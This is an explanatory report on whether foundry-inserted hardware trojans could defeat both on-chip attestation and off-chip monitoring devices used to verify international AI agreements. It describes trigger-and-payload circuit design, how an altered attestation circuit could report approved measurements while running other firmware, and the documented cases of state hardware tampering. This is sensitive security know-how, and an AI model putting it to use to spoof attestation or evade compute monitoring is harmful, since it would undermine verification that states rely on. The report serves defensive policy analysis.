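# Fabrication-Stage Hardware Trojans as a Shared Failure for Attestation Chips and Monitoring Devices

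## What is a hardware trojan, and why does it matter for checking an AI agreement?

A hardware trojan is an unauthorised change to a chip's circuitry that adds hidden behaviour. Someone with access to the chip before it reaches its owner makes the change, and the chip then works as designed until a particular condition triggers the hidden behaviour. Researchers have studied the problem since the 2000s, mostly with military electronics and cryptographic chips in mind.

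Hardware trojans matter for proposed international agreements on AI. Governments may want to limit how companies and armies train and use large AI models, but few would keep to such limits without some way of telling whether others do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that has to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. In an agreement between rivals, a state may well be both. Much of the checking would rely on AI chips that can report what they are running and on separate devices that monitor those chips from outside. The monitoring devices contain chips too, and most chips come from foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. If the same foundry made chips for both purposes, a state might be able to tamper with both there.

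### How a chip gets made, and who handles it

AI accelerators are the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in training and running AI models. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. The stages relevant here begin with the second, design.

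The design company describes the chip in a specialised programming language. It rarely writes the whole description itself, since it can buy finished blocks, such as memory controllers, from other firms. Design software turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It then turns the netlist into a layout, which gives the exact shapes to print on every layer of the chip. By this point the company's own engineers, its block suppliers and the makers of its software have all had a chance to influence the circuit.

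Most chip design companies don't own a factory, so they send the layout file to a foundry. The fabrication stage begins when the foundry receives that file and ends with the finished wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds dozens of copies of a large accelerator. The foundry or a specialist mask shop first makes the masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. Machines then print the patterns onto the wafer one after another, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them.

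Next, test equipment feeds patterns of inputs to each copy of the chip and compares the outputs with what the design predicts. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2021), point out that the foundry does this testing, so it has the test patterns and could design a trojan that none of them would trigger. The foundry or a contractor then cuts the wafer into dies, places the accelerator die next to memory dies from another manufacturer, connects them and encloses them in one package. Someone also has to load each chip's secret keys, a step that Rekhi and colleagues call provisioning. A board assembler solders the packaged chip onto a circuit board among many other components, a server builder fits the board into a machine, and the machine goes to whoever runs the data centre.

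### Trigger and payload

A trojan has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. A toy trojan, close to one that Jain and colleagues draw, needs only two added gates. Suppose one wire in a chip carries a 1 when a password is right and a 0 when it is wrong. For the trigger, the attacker adds an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and connects it to 32 other wires. For the payload, the attacker adds an OR gate, which outputs 1 if any input is 1, and runs the password wire through it together with the trigger's output. The chip checks passwords correctly unless all 32 wires carry a 1 at once, in which case it accepts any password.

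If each wire were equally likely to carry a 0 or a 1, the combination would come up about once in 4.3 billion tries. A test that ran a million random patterns would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it. Wires in real chips are less evenly balanced, and an attacker would prefer the unbalanced ones, so the tester's odds are worse.

Other triggers need a delay or a rare sequence of inputs, according to the taxonomy in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026). *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts payloads into four types by effect: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. The first two are the worrying ones for an AI agreement, because a trojan could change a compliance check or leak a signing key.

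People also use "trojan" for tampering at other points in the supply chain. Where the tampering happens determines who could have done it and what the owner can do about it.

| Point of the change | Who could make it | Does the chip's layout file show it? | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design staff, block suppliers, makers of design software | Yes, among the legitimate circuits | No |
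| Fabrication | Mask makers, foundry staff | No | No |
| Packaging | Packaging contractor | No, if it lies outside the die | Only by replacing the packaged chip |
| Board assembly | Board assembler, anyone handling the board in transit | No, but the board's own drawings may expose it | Sometimes, by replacing the part or the board |
| Firmware (low-level software on the device) | Firmware vendor, anyone able to install an update | No | Usually, by reinstalling |

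The disputed 2018 reports of implants in servers concerned circuit boards, not chip fabrication. Whether a trojan is added during design or fabrication matters most for detection. A trojan added during design is already in the chip's layout file, so comparing the chip with the file won't reveal it. If the foundry adds the trojan, the chip differs from the file, and someone with the file and a good enough microscope has a difference to look for.

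Rekhi and colleagues consider a dishonest designer a greater danger than a dishonest manufacturer. They give a severity of 10 to the case in which designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that the designer knows which states of the circuit are rare and can choose a trigger accordingly, whereas the manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which makes the trojan easier to detect. The scores only rank the cases, so the size of the gaps means little, and they cover threats to a single chip. A designer's trojan stays within the products that use that design, while a foundry handles the layouts of many competing companies. That reach is the reason to worry about the foundry when an agreement relies on several kinds of chip from several designers.

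### Why nobody can patch a fabricated trojan

An owner can patch software by overwriting it, but no update can add or remove a transistor, which is a physical structure in silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that vendors can fix some firmware flaws after manufacture but typically cannot fix flaws in the hardware. Some firmware cannot be updated either, because the first code that a chip runs is often stored in read-only memory. An update can sometimes switch off the feature that uses a bad circuit, but this requires knowing about the trojan, and it is little help if the bad circuit is the one that checks the updates.

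The remedy, then, is a new chip. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators at $120 billion, assuming $30,000 apiece, and cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly that many data centre processors in 2023 alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new chips with stronger security would likely take two to five years, including the time to replace the existing stock, and that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing machines would take one to three. These estimates are for planned upgrades. A Verifier that had just discovered a trojan would also need to find a foundry it trusted more than the one that made the compromised chips.

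### How a chip attests, and how it could lie

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. Its ordinary use is commercial, letting a customer who rents a computer in someone else's data centre verify what is running on it before trusting it (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). NVIDIA has left many details of its system unpublished, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together how the H100 performs attestation, partly by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

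1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret key into fuses on the die. Every chip has a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one small security processor on the die can read it. A certificate from NVIDIA ties the key to a genuine NVIDIA chip.
2. At power-up the chip goes through secure boot. Permanent code on the chip checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each stage then checks the next. On some systems a separate security chip from another company, Microchip, also checks the first piece.
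3. The chip measures what it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software or a configuration that changes if even one bit of the original changes.
4. The chip mixes its fused secret with the firmware measurements to produce a second key, and uses this second key to sign a report with up to 64 measurements. The fused key signs a certificate for the second key.
5. The customer's checking software follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has lapsed. It then checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

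The attestation circuit is the hardware that holds the key and produces the attestations. It can be part of the accelerator, as here, or on a separate security chip.

Everything the software checks in the fifth step is either public or comes from the attestation circuit. A signature shows only which key signed a message. If a foundry altered the circuit so that, once triggered, it reported the reference values whatever firmware was running, the key and signature would still be genuine, the certificates would pass, and the measurements would match. Mixing the measurements into the second key ought to stop unapproved firmware from signing as though it were approved, but the chip does the mixing, and an altered chip could mix in the approved values. A leaked key would do similar damage, since whoever held it could produce that chip's attestations on a different machine.

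Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA's scheme has to withstand an attacker who controls the host computer, tampers with traffic to the accelerator and even replaces its firmware, but they don't include tampering at the factory. That seems reasonable for a company renting computers in the cloud, and much less so for a state whose rival may have influence over the foundry. Baker and colleagues count untrusted supply chains among the inherent problems of on-chip checking, and say the problem is worst for a possible US-Chinese agreement.

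A trojan is not the only way to defeat attestation, and probably not the cheapest. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's equivalent technologies. Outsiders can find these accidental design flaws, and the Verifier can ask for a fix once they are public, whereas only the people who planted a trojan know its trigger.

### Devices that watch from outside

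Monitoring devices are equipment outside the accelerator that observes it. Their appeal is that the Verifier need not rely on the accelerator's own statements.

Network taps copy the data that passes between machines. According to the RAND paper, taps between individual chips would reveal the most but would have to keep up with proprietary links running at terabytes a second. Taps between servers would reveal less, but they would face about 100 gigabytes a second on more open equipment. Even at that slower rate, a one-terabyte drive would fill in ten seconds, so a tap would have to record random samples or process the data on the spot. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that hash the traffic on every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. An auditor could later demand the original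 data and have a separate facility examine it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips with an added "guarantee processor", which could enforce rules as well as check them. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, would also consider building such functions into network cards and switches.

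Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. If they show far more energy or chip time than the declared work needs, something undeclared was probably running. This check is imprecise because an accelerator can run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. Baker and colleagues therefore think the method suits situations where a small fraction of undeclared work does no great harm.

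Someone then has to analyse all this without exposing the Prover's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that the Verifier supplies and secures while the Prover controls what information leaves the building. Such a cluster could examine the logs and re-run random segments of declared training to check whether the results approximately match. Harack and colleagues similarly propose combining narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

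The most direct way to re-run the Prover's work is on the same kind of chip the Prover uses. But Baker and colleagues concede that trojans in those chips could compromise the tests, and that relying on the chips could defeat the purpose of checking from outside. As cross-checks, they suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware, and modelling how the Prover's chips should perform.

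### Six layers, perhaps one factory

The RAND paper combines these pieces, and some that need no special hardware, into six verification layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could check compliance without the other layers. To do so, it must establish whether the Prover did the AI work it declared, whether that work met the rules, whether the known data centres did any other work, and whether there are hidden data centres. The first layer uses on-chip security features such as secure boot and attestation. Two layers are off-chip, one using network taps and the other analog sensors. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

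Baker and colleagues call the six "largely independent". Other proposals also back up one kind of hardware with another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them include on-chip verification, and all four also include off-chip verification.

The value of the backup depends heavily on that independence. Suppose, for illustration, that a cheating state has a 10% chance of getting past each of the three hardware layers. If the chances are independent, it gets past all three 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If there is also a 2% chance that the state controls something that defeats all three at once, its overall chance rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is roughly twenty times higher, and strengthening any single layer barely lowers it. This is a shared failure, meaning that one cause defeats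 two or more layers meant to back each other up.

Baker and colleagues recognize this risk, and they argue for the off-chip layers partly because the Verifier could buy simple devices from suppliers it trusts. The Verifier could also run the same computation on devices from different suppliers to expose a trojan that only one of them had planted. A careful regime could do this, but only if separate suppliers exist for the parts in question. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) names the concentration of the supply chain as one of the things that make a chip's integrity hard to verify. The three personnel layers would survive a corrupt foundry because they rely on people, and a foundry worker might even be the whistleblower. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, so an agreement with demanding limits would rely on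 the hardware. It therefore matters whether the on-chip layer and the two off-chip layers share a factory, and whether tampering there could defeat all three hardware layers at once.

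## Has a chip ever been found that was altered in the factory?

As of December 2026, no government, company or independent researcher has publicly shown that a foundry secretly added a trojan to a chip it was making for a customer. Researchers have had altered chips made for study, and the disputed 2018 server reports were about circuit boards.

For years, people in the field have reported few or no confirmed cases. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018), quoted researchers who knew of no reported hardware trojans in practice. New Electronics' *Trust no-one* found "little in the way of confirmed instances" in commercial hardware but plenty of proofs of concept. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, published after the US CHIPS Act of 2022, John Hallman of the design-software company Siemens EDA said that in an open forum "there really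 are no documented cases". He also called this "the party line" and said hardware people are much more tight-lipped than software people, so he evidently did not consider the public record complete.

States have certainly tampered with hardware elsewhere in the supply chain. The five cases below are among the best documented.

| Case | Where the change happened | Who made it | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
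| US embassy typewriters, 1976–84 | In transit | Soviet intelligence, most likely | The NSA took the machines apart |
| Crypto AG cipher machines, from 1970 | Design | The company, under its secret CIA and West German owners | The agencies' own internal histories |
| Network equipment, around 2010 | In transit | The NSA | A leaked NSA document |
| ProASIC3 chips, reported in 2012 | Chip design | The chip's designer, for a disputed purpose | Researchers' tests on the chip |
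| Hezbollah pagers, 2024 | Battery and device assembly | Israel | The explosions, and the Israeli prime minister's acknowledgement |

### Tampering in transit

The typewriter case is unusually well documented because the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published its own history of it, *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012). In August 1983 the NSA learned that an allied government had found a Soviet bug in its own embassy's equipment. The following spring the agency replaced about ten tons of electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and shipped the old machines to Maryland. About 25 people X-rayed them piece by piece and compared the images with those of standard machines. On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. The NSA and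 the people it trained eventually found sixteen bugged typewriters, thirteen in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate, the oldest of which had arrived in 1976.

A Selectric prints with a ball, and small metal arms control its turn to the right letter. The Soviet engineers had replaced six of these arms with magnetic ones. Sensors in the bar detected the arms' movements, and a transmitter sent the data out by radio, eight characters at a time. Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine, and there was no evidence that any American had helped.

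American inspectors had missed the bugs for about eight years. In 1978 a technician examined typewriters at the embassy but X-rayed only the motor and its starting parts, because he assumed a bug would draw on the machine's power supply. The bugs of that period ran on batteries. Their radio bursts were too short for the inspectors' ageing equipment to detect, and the Soviets could switch the bugs off by remote control when an inspection team was in the building. Even in 1984, many NSA specialists expected to find the bug in a cipher machine.

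The bugs contained integrated circuits more advanced than the NSA's engineers had expected, so the Soviet Union was making special chips for tampering, although it put them into typewriters that had left IBM's factory unaltered. The NSA worked out what it had found by comparing bugged typewriters with clean ones, which would have been impossible if the factory had built the same bug into every Selectric.

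The NSA protected its replacement equipment with seals, tamper-revealing coatings, plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not reproduce, and staples with microscopic markings. To the best of its knowledge, nobody interfered with any of it. A Verifier could ship monitoring devices with similar care, but this would not protect against chips that were altered before the devices were sealed.

The NSA later used the same technique itself. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden. It describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, fitted implants at a secret location, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. Interception is easier to aim at a particular target than tampering at a foundry, because the parcel is already addressed.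 A foundry may not know which of its chips will end up with the target, and a change to the masks goes into every chip made with them.

### Suppliers that belonged to the attacker

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF, drawing on internal CIA and West German intelligence histories, reported that the two agencies had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had its machines designed so that they could break the codes. The Germans left in the 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. The weakness lasted for decades. It was in the design, so comparing a machine with its plans would not have exposed it.

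The nearest thing to a confirmed case inside a chip also comes from Snowden's documents. The New York Times reported in September 2013 that the NSA had found ways into some of the encryption chips that businesses and governments use, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. The newspaper did not name the chips or say which method was used on each. A chipmaker that cooperated could have changed its own design, which would have been simpler than asking a foundry to alter the chip.

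Israel's attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, shows that a state will go as far as becoming the supplier to sabotage a device. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded in Lebanon and Syria, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. Israel had sold the pagers through front companies under a Taiwanese brand, and its prime minister acknowledged the operation that November. Reuters reported that the makers had hidden a thin sheet of explosive between the battery cells, and that Hezbollah had run the pagers through airport scanners without finding anything. The attack didn't require altering a chip, but it matters for monitoring devices because a Verifier that buys from a small supplier it trusts has to be sure who owns that supplier.

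### A backdoor in the silicon, and the argument about its purpose

One well-known finding concerned a chip's circuitry rather than firmware loaded onto it. The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic the buyer configures after purchase, and was sold for military and other uses. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported a hidden way to access that configuration. It was among the undocumented functions of the chip's test port, which engineers use to check a chip after manufacture. Using it required a secret key, which the researchers extracted.

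The draft passage that Schneier (2012) quoted in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* described an American military chip made in China, with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". From those two details, many readers concluded that a Chinese factory had sabotaged the chip. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov treats that story as a rumour that followed the draft's accidental release.

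The manufacturer was Actel, the American company that designed the chip and that Microsemi had since bought. Microsemi replied that the researchers had reached an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, that this facility was disabled on all shipped devices, and that the company had designed nothing to get around its customers' security. The researchers published a rebuttal. Still, Microsemi's reply is close to decisive evidence that the foundry did not add the circuit, because calling it an internal test facility implies that it was part of the company's own design.

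The remaining dispute is about words and intentions, and it is hard to settle by examining the chip. Jason Oberg of the security company Cycuity told Semiconductor Engineering that chips have a manufacturing mode in which everything is open and a production mode in which everything is locked, and that an adversary who can switch a chip back to manufacturing mode has a backdoor. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus added that more complicated chips need more debug modes to get them working. AI accelerators are among the most complicated chips, so an inspector who opened one would probably find undocumented test circuits. The designer could say they were for debugging whether or not that was true. A circuit added by the foundry would be easier to judge if the inspector had the layout file, because the designer would have no reason to claim it.

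### Accusations about AI chips

The first prominent official accusation against an AI accelerator came from China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that let anyone remotely access or control them, and its chief security officer repeated the denial in a blog post the following week. The accusation was against Nvidia and, by implication, the US government, not the foundry.

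American lawmakers did introduce the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department require exporters to adopt security mechanisms, which could include on-site audits, legal attestations (signed statements by companies, not by chips) or location trackers. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists one technical option, location checks in which a chip answers a "ping" from a trusted server at a known place.

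Such a check times how long the chip takes to answer a server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The server normally relies on a signature to confirm that the right chip answered, so a leaked key would defeat this check as it would attestation. A computer near the server could then answer for a chip that smugglers had taken to another continent.

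The industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

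The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga. By July the Senate was moving to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition. This was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026), but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. The version Faisal describes would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. That week Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out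 its chips to use software that can track processors for US government audits.

A tracker that a published law requires is not a trojan, since its maker has authorised and declared it, but it may still make an AI agreement harder to verify. A Chinese buyer would know that the chip contains a feature Washington asked for and would have little means of confirming that the feature does nothing else. If the United States then proposed on-chip attestation to check an agreement, China would have some reason to see it as another American feature it could not fully check.

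### How much the absence of cases can show

The lack of public reports is good evidence against factory trojans only if a trojan would probably have been reported. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether any foundry has ever slipped a trojan into a customer's chip. If the public would have had an 80% chance of hearing about it, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to about 17%. With a 10% chance, the estimate falls only to about 47%. These figures are only illustrative, but most disagreement about the empty record is about how likely the public would have been to hear of a trojan.

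There are reasons to think that an altered chip would be unlikely to be found. Very few people open the chips they buy, and a proper inspection destroys the chip. Firms that open chips to study competitors' products do not normally have the layout file to compare them against. The industry has also not been eager to look. Matthew Hicks, who helped build a well-known experimental trojan, told Semiconductor Engineering that when he first showed his work to manufacturers he "basically got laughed out of the room". SemiWiki reports that Wally Rhines, a veteran of the design-software industry, predicted that chip suppliers will start screening for trojans in earnest only after one has caused serious financial or physical harm.

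A government that found an altered chip might well keep it secret, because publishing the find would show the attacker which implants to abandon and how good the government's inspection methods are. When the NSA discovered the typewriter bugs in July 1984, it briefed its senior staff one at a time in a soundproof chamber. The public learned of the bugs in March 1985 through a leak to CBS News, which infuriated the director of the CIA. Maneki still does not name the ally whose warning started the search.

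On the other hand, secrets of this sort have tended to come out. The typewriters, the intercepted routers and Crypto AG all became public, although Crypto AG took half a century. Governments also have a motive to publish. The US government has warned about Chinese hardware for years, and the Chinese government publicly accused Nvidia without producing an altered chip. Either would presumably have liked to show one. The published part of the Snowden archive is also some evidence against factory tampering, since it includes plans for opening parcels and working with chipmakers but no known case of a foundry altering a customer's chip. However, the archive stops in 2013 and mostly concerns one country's agencies.

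The known cases probably show what attackers have needed to do, not the limit of what they could do. The Soviet Union needed only half an hour to bug a typewriter, and the CIA owned the company whose machines it rigged. Hicks expects attackers to move down a layer as defenders secure the one above, turning first to chip designs, where a trojan is much easier to insert, and later to foundries. A serious AI agreement would guard shipments, audit suppliers and check firmware, which would block the methods used in these cases and make the foundry a more attractive target than it has been so far.

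## What did the 2018 server-implant reports claim, and what has been established?

In *The Big Hack* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 4 October 2018), Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley claimed that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards bought by Apple, Amazon and other organisations. Apple, Amazon and the server maker, Supermicro, all denied it, and Bloomberg stood by its reporters. Even if true, the story would not be evidence of a foundry trojan, because the alleged chip was an extra part on a circuit board. It does show what can follow a public accusation of hardware tampering, which an AI agreement could easily produce.

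### What the reporters alleged

Supermicro is a server company in San Jose, California, that had motherboards made by contract manufacturers in China. Server boards of this kind carry a baseboard management controller, a small second computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its operating system remotely. *The China SuperMicro Hack* (Weaver, 2018) calls this controller effectively "god". It runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the main processor is off. On many servers it can also read the main memory, as Trammell Hudson (2018), a security researcher, explains in *Modchips of the State*, the annotated text of a conference talk.

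Robertson and Riley reported that testers found a chip not much bigger than a grain of rice that was not in the board's original design. They wrote that it looked like a signal conditioning coupler, a common small part, and was connected to the management controller, through which it could contact a computer under Chinese control and let that computer's operators take over the server. A person who had seen pictures said that in one case the chips were thin enough to sit between the layers of the board. Two officials said that operatives from a unit of the People's Liberation Army had inserted the chips during manufacture. The reporters described agents who bribed, threatened or cajoled at least four subcontractors' factories into changing the boards.

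The alleged discovery came in 2015, when Amazon was about to buy Elemental Technologies, a video-processing company that used Supermicro servers. Hackaday (2018) relayed Bloomberg's claim that a private security contractor in Canada found the chips on Elemental's boards. Amazon then supposedly told the US authorities, audited its own servers and found similar chips in a data centre in Beijing. According to Computer Weekly, the reporters implied that this was one reason Amazon sold the data centre to a local operator in 2016. Apple supposedly also found chips in the summer of 2015, reported them to the FBI, and dropped Supermicro a year later for what it called unrelated reasons. One official said almost 30 companies were affected, including a major bank.

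Bloomberg said that 17 unnamed people had confirmed the manipulation of Supermicro's hardware and other parts of the attack. Hudson quotes its descriptions of eleven: six current and former national security officials, two people inside Amazon's cloud business and three senior insiders at Apple. Seventeen is a lot of sources for an investigative story, but readers could not tell how many had seen a chip rather than only heard of one.

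### The denials

Apple (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips or "hardware manipulations" in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under any gag order. It said Bloomberg had brought it versions of the claim for a year and that it had investigated each time. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, when it found an infected driver (software that operates a piece of hardware) on one Supermicro server in a lab. Apple had concluded that the infection was accidental.

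Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, wrote in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security assessment of Elemental, and that the assessors reported no modified chips. He added that Bloomberg had admitted it never saw their report. He also said that the local operator in Beijing had owned the data centres from the start, and that Amazon had transferred the equipment because new Chinese regulations required it. Supermicro (2018) said that no customer had told it of malicious chips and that no US or foreign government agency had contacted it about the allegations.

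The first government statements were milder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had no reason to doubt the assessments by Apple and Amazon, Reuters reported (Faulconbridge and Hosenball, 2018). The US Department of Homeland Security made a similar statement, quoted by HSToday. Both agencies were expressing trust in the companies, and neither described an inspection of its own. Senior American officials soon went further. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen said her department had no evidence to support the article, in remarks later collected by Supermicro (2021). The director of national intelligence said much the same, the FBI's director advised officials to "be careful what you read", and the NSA said the article had left it "befuddled". Even so, the officials called supply-chain threats in general "very real" at a Senate hearing that month, according to CyberScoop.

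Apple and Amazon would have known whether they had found malicious chips and reported them, so their denials are strong evidence that they had not. As listed companies, they had a legal duty not to mislead shareholders, and they could have protected a secret by saying nothing. The denials are weaker evidence about whether any Supermicro board ever carried an implant, because a customer that had missed one would honestly deny finding any.

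Supermicro also paid for an outside investigation. In a letter to customers that December, Supermicro (2018) reported that the investigators had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware" on a representative sample of its boards. The sample included the type of board shown in the article, types the named customers had bought, and newer boards. Joseph Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, cited an unnamed source who identified the firm as Nardello, which SiliconANGLE (2018) described as a New York investigations company led by former federal prosecutors.

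Supermicro did not say in the letter how many boards the firm had tested or who had chosen them. If one board in a hundred carried an implant, a random sample of 50 would contain no implanted boards about 60% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 boards. An attacker who aimed at particular customers would have left most boards of the same type clean. The investigation is therefore strong evidence against an implant on every board of a given type, but only weak evidence against one on a few selected batches.

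### The 2021 follow-up

On 12 February 2021 Robertson and Riley published a second long report and wrote that the first had "only captured part of a larger chain of events". They cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials for the claim that US agencies had scrutinised Chinese exploitation of Supermicro's products for much of the past decade. According to the extract in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021), they reported that the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation around 2012 and used warrants to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers.

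They also described older incidents. In 2010 the US Defense Department had supposedly found thousands of its servers sending network data to China, and in 2014 Intel had supposedly had a similar problem. DCD, a data centre trade publication, attributed the 2010 incident to "secret chips" on the motherboards, but PC Perspective's *Announcing The Supermicro Spy Chip Sequel* (2021) described malicious code in the spare memory of the BIOS chip, which stores a computer's start-up software and is already on every motherboard. Code hidden there is a firmware attack that the owner can in principle erase, so the 2010 claim, even if true, would not confirm the 2018 one.

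One cybersecurity executive did tell Bloomberg that the US Air Force had briefed him on an added chip and that "it was architected onto the final device", meaning that nobody had simply soldered it on afterwards. Robertson and Riley also reported that the government had kept Supermicro servers off classified networks but left many others alone, because it wanted to learn what the hackers were after before revealing what it knew. They did not accuse Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

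Supermicro called the report "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It said the US government had never contacted it about the alleged investigations, and that several of the agencies involved were still using its products. It conceded that, many years earlier, an Intel employee had raised a question that Supermicro could not verify but had acted on. The company also quoted the NSA's reply to Bloomberg that the agency "cannot confirm that this incident—or the subsequent response actions described—ever occurred". That reply does not support the report, though an agency protecting an operation might use the same words.

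Robert Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, noted that the reporters did not try to advance their claims about Apple and Amazon, and now mentioned the two only as companies that had asked for a retraction. Bloomberg never retracted those claims. Hackett thought the best criticism came from Matt Tait, a cybersecurity fellow at the University of Texas, who said the refutations were too blunt and numerous for a story with "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and that Bloomberg should publish any documents it had.

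Bruce Schneier, who had written in 2018 that he didn't think the story was real, called the follow-up report "a major story" and repeated its claim that the US government had known of the attack for years. The follow-up is reasonable evidence that American investigators had suspicions about Supermicro's products. It is much weaker evidence that they found a chip, because the reporters said the outcome of the investigations was unclear.

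### The missing board

Nobody has publicly produced a board with the alleged implant. On the day the story appeared, Weaver thought it plausible and expected independent confirmation "within a few weeks", because almost 30 companies had supposedly received the boards and only one needed to send a compromised server to a security firm. His prediction was reasonable but wrong. Schneier argued similarly in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in bulk, a photograph would already have surfaced.

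ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* reports that OVH, a hosting company that used many Supermicro boards, said it had investigated and found no tampering. Hudson recounts that Sophia D'Antoine of River Loop Security took a Supermicro board apart on commission. She found places where the printed labels did not match the parts, and a component on a test pad that looked like a possible implant until an X-ray showed it was an ordinary inductor.

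The failure to produce a board with an implant is much stronger evidence against this story than the failure to produce an altered die is against foundry tampering. Few people are equipped to check a die, but anyone with a used server and a magnifying glass can at least start inspecting a motherboard. The story could still be true if only a few servers had implants and the government collected them all. But then almost 30 companies, or whichever of them knew, would have had to keep quiet for years.

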